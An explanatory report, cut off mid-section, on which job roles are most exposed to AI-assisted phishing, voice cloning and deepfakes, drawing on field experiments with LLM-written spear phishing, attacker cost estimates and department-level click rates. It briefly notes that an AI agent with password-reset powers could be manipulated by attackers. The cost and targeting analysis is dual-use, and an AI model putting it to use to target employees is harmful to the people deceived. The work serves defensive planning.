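# Which roles in an organization are most vulnerable to AI-enabled social engineering, and how to protect them

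## What makes a role a weak point

Social engineering means deceiving a person into an action that helps an attacker. The action can look trivial, such as opening a file, reading a code aloud, or changing one line in a payroll record. *Social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects several official definitions. Some cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. The definition from NIST's digital identity guidelines also covers gaining unauthorized access and committing fraud. An employer needs the broader definition because an employee can do great damage without revealing any secret.

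A payroll clerk might receive an email that appears to come from a colleague, saying he has changed banks and asking for this month's salary to go to the new account. The clerk updates the record, and on payday the real colleague notices that his salary is missing. The attacker didn't have to break into a computer, because updating bank details is a routine part of the clerk's job.

### How the deception arrives

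That request came by email, but it could have come by other routes. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually meant to get the target to click a link, reveal a password or download a file. Spear phishing is phishing written for one person or organization. It once took an attacker hours of research, but with AI it takes little effort. *Phishing* (2021), a short guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls it "whaling" when the target is a high-profile individual.

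Text messages can carry the same links as emails, and *Common Forms of Social Engineering* (2020), a US government list, puts attacks over "other messaging platforms" under the same heading. Workplace chat belongs there too. A message in the company's chat tool looks like it comes from a colleague because nearly all the others do.

Voice phishing is social engineering by phone or voice message, sometimes with a cloned voice. CISA's *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks* warns that internet telephony lets callers falsify the number on the display, and that they exploit the trust people still place in the phone. Software can now also imitate faces on video calls.

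Attackers also use several channels and several people in the same attack. CISA describes an attacker who poses as a new employee, a repair worker or a researcher, collects a few facts from one person, and uses them to sound credible to the next. The employee who reveals information may therefore work in a different department from the employee whose action causes the damage.

### Susceptibility, exposure and consequence

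People who disagree about which role is the weak point often mean different things by the term. Some may mean susceptibility, the probability that a person in the role complies with one deceptive request. Others may mean exposure, the number of deceptive requests that reach the role in a given period, or consequence, the damage that follows if a person in the role complies and no later control stops the attack.

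Official advice can blur the different reasons a role is vulnerable. In *Phishing attacks*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks employers to give extra support to "more vulnerable" staff. It includes customer-facing departments, which may receive a lot of unsolicited email, and staff who interest attackers more because they handle sensitive information, manage money or administer IT systems. Both groups deserve the help, but the customer-service team's risk comes from the volume of email, while the administrator's comes mostly from what an attacker could do with the account. NCSC does not say how readily either group complies with fraudulent requests.

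Risk analysts make much the same three-way split. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard for estimating losses, separates threat event frequency, susceptibility and loss magnitude. Figures borrowed from a FAIR analysis can mislead, however, because the FAIR Institute defines susceptibility as the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event, which depends on technical controls as well as the person. Suppose an employee types a password into a fake page, but the login also requires a hardware key that the attacker lacks. The employee complied, which counts toward susceptibility as defined above, but in FAIR terms no loss event took place.

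The same standard helps assess exposure by splitting the frequency of attacks into how often an attacker comes into contact with a target and how likely the attacker is to act afterward, which depends on the value, effort and risk the attacker expects. A job can attract many deceptive requests because its address is easy to find or it looks lucrative. A count of requests also doesn't measure their quality, and one researched message may be more dangerous than fifty crude ones. NCSC expects sophisticated spear phishing against people with access to money or systems.

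Much of a person's susceptibility to social engineering comes from their job. *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity* (Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to assess human weaknesses, treats occupation as something that shapes a vulnerability, not as a vulnerability in itself. It lists time pressure, multitasking and interruptions among the conditions that vary from day to day. The same person may be more careful in one job than in another, or less careful at busy times such as the end of the financial year.

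### A salesperson, a chief executive and a help-desk agent

Salespeople depend on messages from strangers. Their addresses are on the website, and an unexpected attachment may be an order. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann et al., 2025), a study of phishing tests at 36 organizations, notes that sales and marketing staff must be receptive to incoming opportunities. Their exposure is high, and their susceptibility probably is too, since the job rewards the openness that an attacker needs. The consequences of a compromise are serious but usually more limited, because a typical sales account gives access to a mailbox and some customer records and can't be used to pay suppliers or alter other people's accounts.

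Attackers target chief executives because they are valuable. NCSC advises organizations to limit what they publish about high-profile members, because attackers use such details in whaling. A chief executive's susceptibility may still be quite low if an assistant screens the mail and the chief executive seldom handles routine requests. The consequence of a successful attack depends more on the company than on the title. Some chief executives can release a large payment alone, while others have no more system access than a middle manager. Even then, their mailbox holds confidential plans, and messages from their account carry authority with everyone who receives them.

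Help-desk staff, often contractors, reset passwords and restore access for other employees. Nearly all their callers are real employees who cannot log in, so their exposure to deceptive requests may be low. Their susceptibility could be high or low, because they have probably been trained to check identities, but their job is to help locked-out people quickly. The consequence of a mistake is severe, since one wrong reset gives an attacker somebody else's account, perhaps an administrator's. An employer who counted only deceptive requests would rank the help desk among the safer departments.

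These examples describe typical jobs, but a job title is a poor guide to an account's privileges. NCSC observes that the damage an attacker can do is proportionate to the privileges of the stolen account. A salesperson who kept administrator rights from an earlier job is therefore a high-consequence employee. An employer can score its roles on all three qualities and rank them, provided it checks what each account can actually do.

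### How employers measure susceptibility

The usual tool is a phishing simulation. The employer sends its own staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and records what they do.

In the phishing tests that Braun and colleagues describe, the employer, or a company it hires, writes an email and gives each recipient a separate identification number. The email contains a link and a tracking pixel, a tiny image that loads from the tester's server when the recipient opens the message. Both carry the recipient's number. The link leads to a page that typically imitates a login form. If the employee fills it in, the tester records the submission but not what the employee typed, and a final page reveals that the email was a test. In their study, they kept counting for seven days after the last email to allow for illness and holidays. Some employers also add a button for reporting suspicious mail.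 The company studied for 15 months in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) had one, and its employees could tick a box to say that they had already followed the link or opened the attachment.

The result is four counts: opens, clicks, submissions and reports.

Opens are the least reliable measure. Braun and colleagues found that some security tools load the tracking pixel automatically, which inflates the count, while email programs that block images hide real opens. Opening a message also does little harm on a computer with up-to-date software. An accurate count would still be useful, because it would separate employees who resisted a message from those who never saw it. Lain and colleagues could not make this distinction because their partner company did not record opens.

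The click rate is the share of delivered test messages whose link the recipient clicked. Security managers quote this figure most often, but it has its own false positives because some security software follows links automatically. Braun and colleagues removed these visits by examining network addresses and the labels browsers use to identify themselves, but they concede that only a later submission proves that a human clicked. A click is also only a step toward compliance, and many employees who click go no further, though a click alone can do harm, for instance through an unpatched software flaw.

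The submission rate, the share of delivered test messages after which the recipient entered data on the fake page, comes closer to measuring susceptibility. It can overstate susceptibility, because a suspicious employee who types nonsense may be counted as a victim. This happened at Lain and colleagues' partner company, which never checked whether the passwords were real, for data protection reasons. The rate can also understate susceptibility if the tester divides by all messages, including those that led to a page with no form. Braun and colleagues therefore separate campaigns with a form from those without one.

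Reports, unlike clicks, show whether the organization would hear about an attack. An employee can click on a message and still report it a minute later, so *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) counts "safe handling" only when someone reports without clicking. The NCSC wants employers to count reports as well as clicks, and warns that staff who fear punishment will hide their mistakes. A low number of reports may mean that few people noticed the test, or that they noticed and were afraid to report it. Researchers have argued that simulations damage trust and reduce reporting, but CREST, a British center for research on security threats, cautions that some of these claims have not been tested directly.

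It is also hard to tell from repeated tests why some employees keep clicking. In the university program that Hydari and colleagues analyzed, every click led straight to a training page, so only people who had already failed received training. If the same employees click again, the earlier click and its training may have changed their behavior, or they may have a lasting trait or a high-pressure job that makes them likelier to click. A count of repeat clickers isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and they call for different remedies.

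Comparing one role with another is harder still. NPSA's *Don't take the bait* (2017), a guide from Britain's National Protective Security Authority and the University of Bath, recommends using equal-sized groups that differ only in the factor of interest and sending them all the same or very similar emails over the same period. This is sound experimental practice, but the same email can be harder to detect in one job than in another. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, give the example of an unpaid invoice. A person whose job is paying invoices tends to notice what makes the message convincing and discount what is odd about it, while someone who never handles invoices tends to do the reverse. If an employer sends that email to the whole company, the finance team may look gullible, and a fake sales inquiry may make the sales team look gullible instead.

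Steves and colleagues propose rating each test message for each audience by the number of visible warning signs and how well its story fits the recipients' work. Without such a rating, even a low click rate means little. NIST's *The Phish Scale* explains that the test may have been too easy, irrelevant to the recipients or similar to an earlier one, and that the result may create a "false sense of security". A researcher at NCSC said in ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests*, "You can get any result you want by adjusting the emails". To compare roles, an employer probably does best to send several messages, some common to everyone and some fitted to each job.

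Simulations may be of little use for the roles with the most power, though. A help-desk agent who never clicks a bad link might still reset a password for a persuasive caller, and an email test cannot detect that. Fraudulent orders from executives are awkward to simulate. Lain and colleagues' partner company tried a test message that impersonated the chief executive, but canceled it after it confused staff. NPSA also advises testing as many people as possible, but a company has one chief executive and perhaps six help-desk agents, too few for a reliable click rate in either role.

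### Decisions that depend on the answer

An employer first has to decide where to put controls. NCSC's layers of defense match the three meanings fairly well. Filtering mail and publishing less about staff lower exposure, helping people recognize suspicious messages lowers susceptibility, and limiting what a stolen account can do lowers consequence. An employer that has not identified which problem a role has can easily choose the wrong control. For example, sending the help desk on another phishing course still leaves every agent able to reset an administrator's password.

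An insider threat model describes how an organization's own people could harm it. Papatsaroucha and colleagues separate intentional threats from unintentional ones. Organizations that model only malicious insiders look for grievances, money troubles and deliberate rule-breaking. A deceived insider, whom an outsider has tricked into harming the organization, may show none of these. Whether to include such people depends on what they can access, so a loyal help-desk contractor belongs in the model.

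Employers and AI developers must also decide which AI systems to restrict. A model that writes messages or clones voices can raise exposure and susceptibility across many organizations at once, because attackers can use it to send more deceptive requests and make them more convincing. Limits on what the model will produce address this. With an AI agent, which can take actions such as reading mail or changing accounts, the concern is consequence. If an agent can reset passwords, an attacker can use that power by manipulating the agent or deceiving the employee who instructs it. The agent's permissions need the same scrutiny as a help-desk worker's.

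## Judging which roles AI has made worth attacking

For years, spear phishing took too much effort for attackers to use it on most employees. According to the training company Phishing Tackle's *Spear Phishing Just Got Automated, and Cheap* (2026), attackers mostly kept targeted messages for people such as finance directors and system administrators, and sent everyone else the same crude template.

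AI has reduced the effort needed to deceive someone without changing how much an attacker gains from each victim. The roles it has newly put at risk are those where an attacker always gained something from a successful deception, but too little to justify an hour of work. To identify these roles, an employer needs a rough idea of how much effort a deception now takes.

### A test on a university's staff

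The best evidence on cost comes from a field experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which sent test emails to 7,741 staff at a German university. The software ran a web search on an employee's email address, used a language model (an AI system that writes text) to condense the results into a short profile, and used another to write an email tailored to that profile.

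The software found public information on 4,010 employees and wrote personalized emails to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher with phishing experience wrote to another 100 by hand, allowing five minutes per person for reading and two for writing. The other 600, and every employee the software had found nothing about, received a generic email, either a password notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by a language model.

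| Kind of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, automated | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues base the 10.0 percent click rate for automated personal emails on emails sent and the other three rates on emails delivered, but this makes little difference. The January version of their paper puts the click rate for personal emails at 2.74 times the generic rate, while *AI Goes Phishing*, an August announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, puts it at 2.4 times. The counts reproduce 2.74 if you combine automated and hand-written personal emails (354 clicks from 3,276 delivered, against 144 from 3,653 for generic emails). BIFOLD doesn't explain its figure,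 but it may compare automated personal emails with hand-written generic ones, since 10.0 divided by 4.1 is 2.4. In their abstract for the August conference, Czybik and colleagues say only that personalization "almost triples" the click rate.

Both ratios probably overstate how much personalization helped. Most recipients of the generic emails had no public information online, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as seldom using their university mailbox. A fairer comparison uses only the 600 generic-email recipients who did have public information. They clicked on 32 of the 547 emails that arrived, or 5.9 percent, so the automated personal emails did about 1.8 times as well. Some of that advantage may come from the subject matter, since the personal emails tended to be conference invitations and offers of collaboration, which may tempt an academic more than a password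 notice.

Other features of the experiment held the click rate down. The researchers used small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. Anyone can download such models and run them privately, where an AI company's safeguards don't apply. About a week before the first emails went out, the employees had also received training material and a warning.

The university exempted the test emails from its spam filter, which could have raised the number of clicks. The effect may have been small, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them. The researchers also note that a defender who noticed the recurring sender names could have blocked the campaign.

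### What a click costs the attacker

Producing 4,010 personal emails cost about $120, mostly for computing, or $0.03 each. One email in ten led to a click, so each click cost the attacker $0.30. Writing 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that is about $600, or $6 an email and $25 for each of the 24 clicks. The hand-written emails were more than twice as likely to get a click, but each click cost about 80 times as much.

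Whether $0.30 is cheap depends on what a click is worth to the attacker, and most clicks are worth nothing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, assume that a successful attack yields $136 and that 0.6, 2.35 or 7.9 percent of clicks lead to one. An average click is then worth $0.82, $3.20 or $10.74. These values are rough, because the $136 is an industry estimate and the percentages are the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers.

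All three values lie between $0.30 and $25. On these assumptions, an attacker loses money by writing to an ordinary employee by hand but makes money by automating the emails. At the middle conversion rate, a successful attack has to yield about $13 to cover the cost of the automated emails, down from about $1,060 for hand-written ones.

This makes a large part of the staff worth attacking. Colleagues trust email from an accounts assistant, a personnel administrator or a junior engineer, and each has access to some useful records. Targeting one of them was rarely worth an hour of research, but it can easily be worth $13.

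Automation increases the exposure of junior and mid-level staff without making executives any safer. If a click is worth more than about $42, an attacker still earns more per target from a hand-written email than from an automated one, because the higher click rate outweighs the extra $6 cost. The attacker can keep writing personally to the chief executive and the payments manager while using software to target everyone else.

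The calculation leaves out the cost of building the software, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours of work, or $16,120 at an American engineer's wage. If one email in ten produces a click worth $3.20, an attacker would have to send about 56,000 emails to earn that back. Someone who buys or copies a tool would need to send far fewer. But an attacker who has paid to build one has a strong incentive to email whole organizations, including employees nobody would have targeted individually.

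It also leaves out the work that follows a click, which neither study measured. Automation makes nearly everyone worth emailing, but an attacker who gets 330 clicks in two weeks may not have time to exploit them all, and would presumably start with the accounts that would let them do the most.

### Why the people with the most public information clicked least

Czybik and colleagues split the recipients of automated emails into three similar-sized groups by the length of the profile the software had written for each person. Employees with long profiles clicked on only 6.3 percent of the emails delivered to them, compared with 12.7 percent for those with short profiles and 12.1 percent for those with medium ones. The researchers had expected richer profiles to make the emails more convincing.

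The generic emails, which had the same text for everyone, give little sign that this is because well-known people are more careful. The group with long profiles clicked on 10 of 183 generic emails, and so did the group with short profiles. These numbers are small, but they suggest that personalization more than doubled the click rate among people with short profiles and barely changed it among those with long ones.

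That fits the researchers' explanation that the software handled abundant material badly. It repeated the facts when it found only a few about someone, so the email was short and specific. When it found many, it paraphrased, left out telling details and drifted from the subject. The researchers measured how much of the source wording survived at each step. The profiles of the most visible people shared much less vocabulary with their source web pages than the other groups' profiles did. The step from profile to email differed only slightly, with a median of 17 percent of the profile's words reappearing in the email, against 18 percent in the other groups.

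An employer shouldn't expect this weakness to last. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models had, and a human writer given seven minutes got a click rate of 24 percent.

Even so, the finding undermines the common rule of protecting the most visible people first. The rule assumes that attackers have to choose their targets and that they choose people they have heard of, but software can work through a whole staff directory without choosing. The rule also assumes that more published information makes a person easier to deceive, and in this experiment it did not. Employees were exposed to a personalized email if they could be found at all, as about half the staff could, and a departmental web page could be enough.

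Visibility is a poor reason to give executives special protection. The payments they can approve and the authority their messages carry are better reasons, and both apply equally to a deputy with no public profile. The experiment doesn't show that executives are hard to fool, because it sorted people by the length of a machine-written profile. A professor with a long list of publications may have ranked as highly visible without controlling any money.

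### A smaller test with much higher click rates

Heiding and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 101 people and got far more alarming results. The click rate was 12 percent for generic emails, 54 percent for both emails by human experts and fully automated emails, and 56 percent for automated emails that a person had checked and corrected. Taken at face value, these results mean that AI already matches an expert and that half of any workforce will click.

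The participants were volunteers rather than a workforce. The researchers recruited them at universities with flyers and group emails, offered a $5 gift card, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Participants gave their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made it easy for the software to find the right person. Czybik and colleagues, by contrast, wrote to employees who had not volunteered and had just received instructions to delete anything suspicious. Even the generic email did about three times as well in Heiding and colleagues' smaller study, so much of the difference must come from the people and the setting. Better AI probably explains some of the rest, since that study mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of 2024.

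Each group had only about 25 members. With 14 clicks from 26 people, the true click rate for automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 percent. The finding that automated emails did as well as those by human experts is even less certain. The experts wrote one email to suit a range of research interests and did not research each recipient, and a formatting error changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 copies. Of the people who got the faulty version, 72 percent clicked, which implies that about 38 percent of the other 13 did.

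The study's cost figures are more useful. Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while automating one cost roughly four cents. At $50 an hour and a click rate of 54 percent for both, each click cost about $52 by hand and about nine cents with automation, after adding a cent per automated email for domain names. The gap is even wider than in the larger experiment, so the conclusion about junior staff doesn't depend on which click rate an employer believes.

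Newer work points the same way, but the evidence is ratings of suspicion, not clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written spear phishing as less suspicious than real examples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Those real examples may have been clumsier than most phishing, since somebody had recognized them. Both field experiments used models that are now well behind the best available, so their figures for automated emails are more likely to be too low than too high for an attacker with current tools. Neither experiment compared departments, so employers have to estimate those differences from other evidence.

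### Cloned voices and video

Most experiments on cloned voices test whether listeners can tell them from real ones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and played short clips to 604 listeners. Some of them heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, they said yes about 80 percent of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, they typically said yes about 11 percent of the time.

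The rest heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Longer clips were easier to judge, so an employee on a long call may do somewhat better.

Knowing the speaker does not reliably protect people from voice clones. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies, many of which found detection accuracy between 60 and 80 percent. In one of them, though, people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognized it as a clone only 37 percent of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 30 people did an easy memory task while listening, and the task did not generally make them worse at spotting clones. A busy help desk shift is much more demanding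 than that task, so the result may not apply there.

The evidence on training is mixed. Gohsen and colleagues cite a study in which training helped, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that a short course changed listeners' brain responses without making them better at telling AI voices from human ones.

Recognizing a cloned voice does not guarantee that someone will refuse the caller's request. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Overall, 16.5 percent said that they would or might, rising to 36 percent for a call in the cloned voice of a sister in distress. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not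 the participant believed the voice was human.

Employers shouldn't use 16.5 percent as the susceptibility of any role, because the participants were members of the public imagining how they would respond to calls about bank cards, donations and relatives. None of the calls involved a work request, such as resetting a colleague's password.

The economics are a better guide to which roles are at risk. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary, estimates that a human caller paid American wages loses $27 an hour on such scams. Three of the six AI voice systems would earn $1 to $3 an hour, and the other three would lose money. Even the profitable systems would need 226 to 655 days of continuous calling to recover their development costs.

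Mass voice phishing is therefore close to breaking even, while mass spear phishing by email looks clearly profitable. Those estimates are for attacks on consumers, and a call that ends with a reset administrator account or a diverted supplier payment is worth far more. For now, cheap AI voices probably add most to the risk for roles where answering the phone is part of the job and one successful call is worth a lot to an attacker, such as the help desk and accounts payable. They add less to the risk for junior staff in general.

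Results for video are less consistent. Barrington and colleagues mention studies in which viewers did only slightly better than chance at spotting fake videos of people talking, and a large study of political speeches in which accuracy reached 80 percent or more. Politicians are unusually familiar, so the lower figures may better reflect how well people would spot a fake of a colleague they see once a month. A warning may not be enough either. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a fake video about a suspected crime still influenced viewers who had been told it was fake.

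None of these experiments put an employee on a live video call with a convincing copy of the boss. Surveys by security vendors, even those that cover this kind of attack, can show that companies are worried or that attempts occur, but not how likely a finance clerk is to comply. The vendors usually have a remedy to sell, and the companies can report only the fakes they noticed and may mistake an odd call for a deepfake.

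### A rise in attacks by familiar methods

Reports from companies and governments suggest that attackers have noticed that AI lowers the cost of social engineering. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) cites recent reporting of a rise in attempted attacks using voice phishing, in which callers use cloned voices to pose as trusted contacts and persuade employees to grant access to internal systems.

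In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

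That statement covers cyberattacks in general, so it doesn't show how many began by deceiving an employee or which jobs those employees held. It is consistent with the experiments, where AI's clearest effect was on the price of an attack. If the methods are familiar, an employer may need few new kinds of protection, but it may have to extend its existing ones to people whose jobs once seemed too minor to need them.

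## Estimating susceptibility by job function

If attackers can write to every employee, an employer needs to know whether some jobs make people easier to deceive. Several research teams have sent test emails to large workforces and compared the results by job. Sales and marketing staff did worst in one study, nurses in another, branch workers in a third, and human resources and payroll staff in a fourth. Some of these gaps are real, but most are modest, and several depend on the particular email or on a handful of people.

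### Clicks and submissions give different rankings

Braun and colleagues made the widest comparison. They had data from 96 test campaigns at 36 organizations, but only 14 of the organizations recorded departments in a usable way. Because companies name their departments differently, the researchers sorted staff into three broad groups. Finance and administration staff clicked on 7 percent of the emails they received, production and operations staff on 9 percent, and sales and marketing staff on 14 percent.

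On those figures, a salesperson is twice as likely to click as a finance clerk. But in many of the tests, the link led to a page with no form, so clicking was the only possible mistake. The ranking changes if you subtract one set of counts from the department totals to separate those tests from the ones that asked for data.

| Department | Clicks, no form | Clicks, with form | Submissions, with form |
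|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and administration | 5.0% (23 of 462) | 9.5% (24 of 252) | 3.6% (9 of 252) |
| Production and operations | 9.5% (269 of 2,823) | 8.9% (327 of 3,656) | 4.4% (160 of 3,656) |
| Sales and marketing | 17.7% (59 of 334) | 7.9% (18 of 228) | 3.1% (7 of 228) |

Sales staff clicked most when the linked page had no data-entry form and least when it had one. Finance staff did the opposite. Braun and colleagues suggest that the emails leading to a form were often alarming, such as warnings about a breached account, and that alarming emails make people careful. If so, the 14 percent mostly reflects how readily salespeople respond to something that looks harmless or promising.

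The submission rates of 4, 4 and 3 percent are too close to rank the departments. They also don't prove that the departments are equally susceptible, because they rest on only nine submissions in finance and seven in sales. With groups of that size, the tests could reliably detect a difference only if one rate was about three times the other.

Salespeople appear to have clicked more often because they opened more of the emails. Sales and marketing opened 53 percent of their emails, while finance and administration opened only 22 percent. Of the people who opened an email, 26 percent clicked in sales and 30 percent in finance. Open counts are unreliable, but if these are roughly right, salespeople were no worse than finance staff at judging an email once they had opened it.

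Click rates are a better guide to which staff will submit information to a phishing page in some workplaces than in others. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) tested 7,041 email accounts at a German university hospital. In every staff group, between 84 and 88 percent of the people who clicked typed something into the fake login page and submitted it, so clicks and submissions ranked the groups identically. But *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that human resources and payroll staff at a large American university had the highest click rate of nine job roles but the lowest submission rate.

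### The choice of email can matter more than the job

The hospital study has the best design for comparing jobs. Tolsdorf and colleagues wrote 12 emails that differed in ten features, such as whether the subject was payroll or an email account and whether the greeting used the recipient's name. They randomly split each of four staff groups into 12 parts and sent each part a different email. Every group received the same mix, so a group could not appear more susceptible just because it had received more tempting emails.

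Submission rates ranged from 23.3 percent in administration and IT to 29.0 percent in nursing and functional services. The difference between these two groups was clear, but the other three groups were too close together to rank. Across emails, rates ranged from 18 to 40 percent, a spread nearly four times as wide as the one across staff groups.

Four months later, the researchers tested 11 protective measures. Everyone received the same email offering a cafeteria voucher, but a comparison group had no added protection. This second round did not reproduce the ranking from the first.

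| Staff group | Clicks, January | Submissions, January | Submissions, voucher email in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing and functional services | 33.9% | 29.0% | 12.9% |
| Medical service | 29.4% | 25.8% | 17.0% |
| Other staff | 28.7% | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| Administration and IT | 27.4% | 23.3% | 12.0% |

Nursing staff went from the highest rate to nearly the lowest, so someone who saw only the May results would not pick them out for extra help. The "other" staff, who include cleaners, kitchen workers and technicians, now performed worst. The May groups were small, with about 225 people in nursing and 162 in the "other" group, but an 11-point gap between groups of that size would rarely arise by chance.

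In the January emails, a payroll story raised the submission rate of medical staff by 9.8 points compared with a story about their email account, but it made little difference to administration and IT. Using the recipient's name raised the nursing group's rate by 6.2 points and had no clear effect on any other group. A job's susceptibility therefore varies with the kind of request, so a test can't measure it as a single value.

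Other studies have found similar results. The security company F-Secure sent one of four emails to each of 82,402 people at four organizations. According to Help Net Security's *People working in IT related roles equally susceptible to phishing attempts*, 22 percent of the people sent a fake announcement about vacation time clicked on it, compared with 6 percent of those sent a notice about a problem with an online service.

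An attacker could use software to send the nurses one story and the accountants another, and each group might do worse than it did in a test with one generic email.

### Categories that hide the differences

Lain and colleagues also used the same messages for everyone. Their partner company chose 14,733 employees at random and sent each of them eight test emails, in random order, over 15 months. The researchers grouped people by how they used computers at work rather than by department. Some used them frequently for varied office tasks such as accounting, marketing or IT. Others, such as the team leaders of field workers, rarely used them. A third group, mostly staff in the company's shops and branches, used them every day but mainly for one specialized program.

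Users of specialized programs clicked and submitted data more often than the other two groups. Frequent and infrequent users did about equally well, although one might expect experience with computers to protect people. Lain and colleagues suggest that employees who seldom get email at work may be suspicious of any message, while branch workers have to deal with email as part of the job.

This finding is compatible with the high click rate that Braun and colleagues found in sales, because the two studies group people differently. Braun and colleagues compared accountants with marketers, but the other study would count them all as frequent users. A branch worker might also belong to sales in one company and operations in another.

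Broad categories can also hide the role an employer cares about. Braun and colleagues grouped human resources with finance, and IT with manufacturing, research and every department that didn't fit elsewhere. An employer therefore can't use their figures to learn how payroll staff or system administrators behave.

The hospital's administration and IT group had only 746 members. The researchers wanted at least 100 people for each email, so they added employees from the "other" category to bring the group to 1,200. More than a third of the resulting group therefore worked in neither administration nor IT. This probably changed the estimate very little. If the added people behaved like the rest of the "other" category, the true rate for administration and IT was about 22.8 percent instead of 23.3. But the estimate still combines two kinds of work with very different access to the hospital's systems.

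Bethany and colleagues grouped the same university employees by role and by department. Human resources and payroll had the highest click rate by role, at 14.3 percent, and the business school had the highest by department, at 16.9 percent. (The researchers name the architecture school instead in their discussion, but their table lists it at 13.3 percent.) Neither ranking is wrong, but an employer would train different people depending on which one it used.

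Departments also differ in who works there. *Human factors in phishing* (Öner, Çetin and Savaş, 2025) analyzed two years of monthly tests on 8,102 employees of a large European financial organization. Its statistical model included department, age, gender, education, job level and length of service, which helps separate the effect of a job from the effect of the people who hold it. Older employees were more susceptible and men less so, and the researchers recommend tailoring training to departments as well as demographic groups.

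A raw comparison of departments mixes the effects of the job with those of the people who do it. Lain and colleagues, for example, found no effect of gender once they accounted for how people used computers. Women held most of the jobs that involved a single specialized program, so a simple comparison of men and women would partly have measured the effect of the job. Conversely, a department can look careless because of the age of its staff.

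Length of service could also distort comparisons between job functions. *Human cyber risk in the onboarding process*, an analysis of simulated phishing at 237 organizations, puts susceptibility at 71 percent for people in their first 90 days and 49 percent for longer-serving employees. On those figures, a department where one person in five is new would score about 53 percent, and one where one in twenty is new about 50 percent, even if the work itself had no influence. That gap is more than half as large as the gap between the hospital's nurses and its administrators. High-turnover departments such as call centers may therefore need better induction more than they need role-specific measures.

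### Rates that rest on a few people

Bethany and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown by role. Each of a university's 9,129 employees received one of six emails that appeared to come from inside the university. GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, wrote three, and a communications professional wrote the other three. The two sets were about equally effective, with 5.4 percent of recipients entering data after an AI-written email and 4.8 percent after a human-written one.

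| Role | Recipients | Clicks | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources and payroll | 42 | 14.3% | 2.4% |
| Student roles | 3,193 | 14.1% | 6.8% |
| IT and information security | 201 | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Finance | 202 | 12.9% | 5.4% |
| Faculty and research | 1,875 | 11.6% | 4.7% |
| Student services and advising | 250 | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Administration and leadership | 408 | 11.0% | 5.1% |
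| Athletics | 122 | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| Other roles | 2,836 | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| All | 9,129 | 11.5% | 5.1% |

The 14.3 percent click rate for human resources and payroll represents six people out of 42, too few to conclude that the department is the most susceptible in the university. If one fewer person had clicked, the rate would have been 11.9 percent and the role would have dropped to fourth place. The true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 28 percent. The low submission rate is also uncertain because it represents one person, and the true figure could be below 1 percent or as high as 12 percent.

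Differences between the emails add to the uncertainty. Click rates ranged from under 5 percent for a job offer to over 21 percent for a message from the recipient's supervisor. Human resources and payroll had 42 people, so about seven received each of the six emails. If by chance a few more received the supervisor's message, the role would look more susceptible.

The result for student workers is much firmer. Of the 3,193 people in student roles, 6.8 percent entered data, compared with 4.2 percent of everyone else. In groups that large, a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Bethany and colleagues suggest inexperience as the reason. The role with the clearest excess is therefore junior and probably has limited access.

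Sutter et al. (2022), in *Influential factors of Phishing awareness training*, conclude that training should concentrate on individual users instead of large groups. The numbers above partly support this, because most people in the most susceptible role resisted and some people in the least susceptible role did not. An employer still has to consider roles when deciding which jobs need a stronger login or a second approver, because those protections must work even when a different person holds the job.

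### Whether IT staff do better

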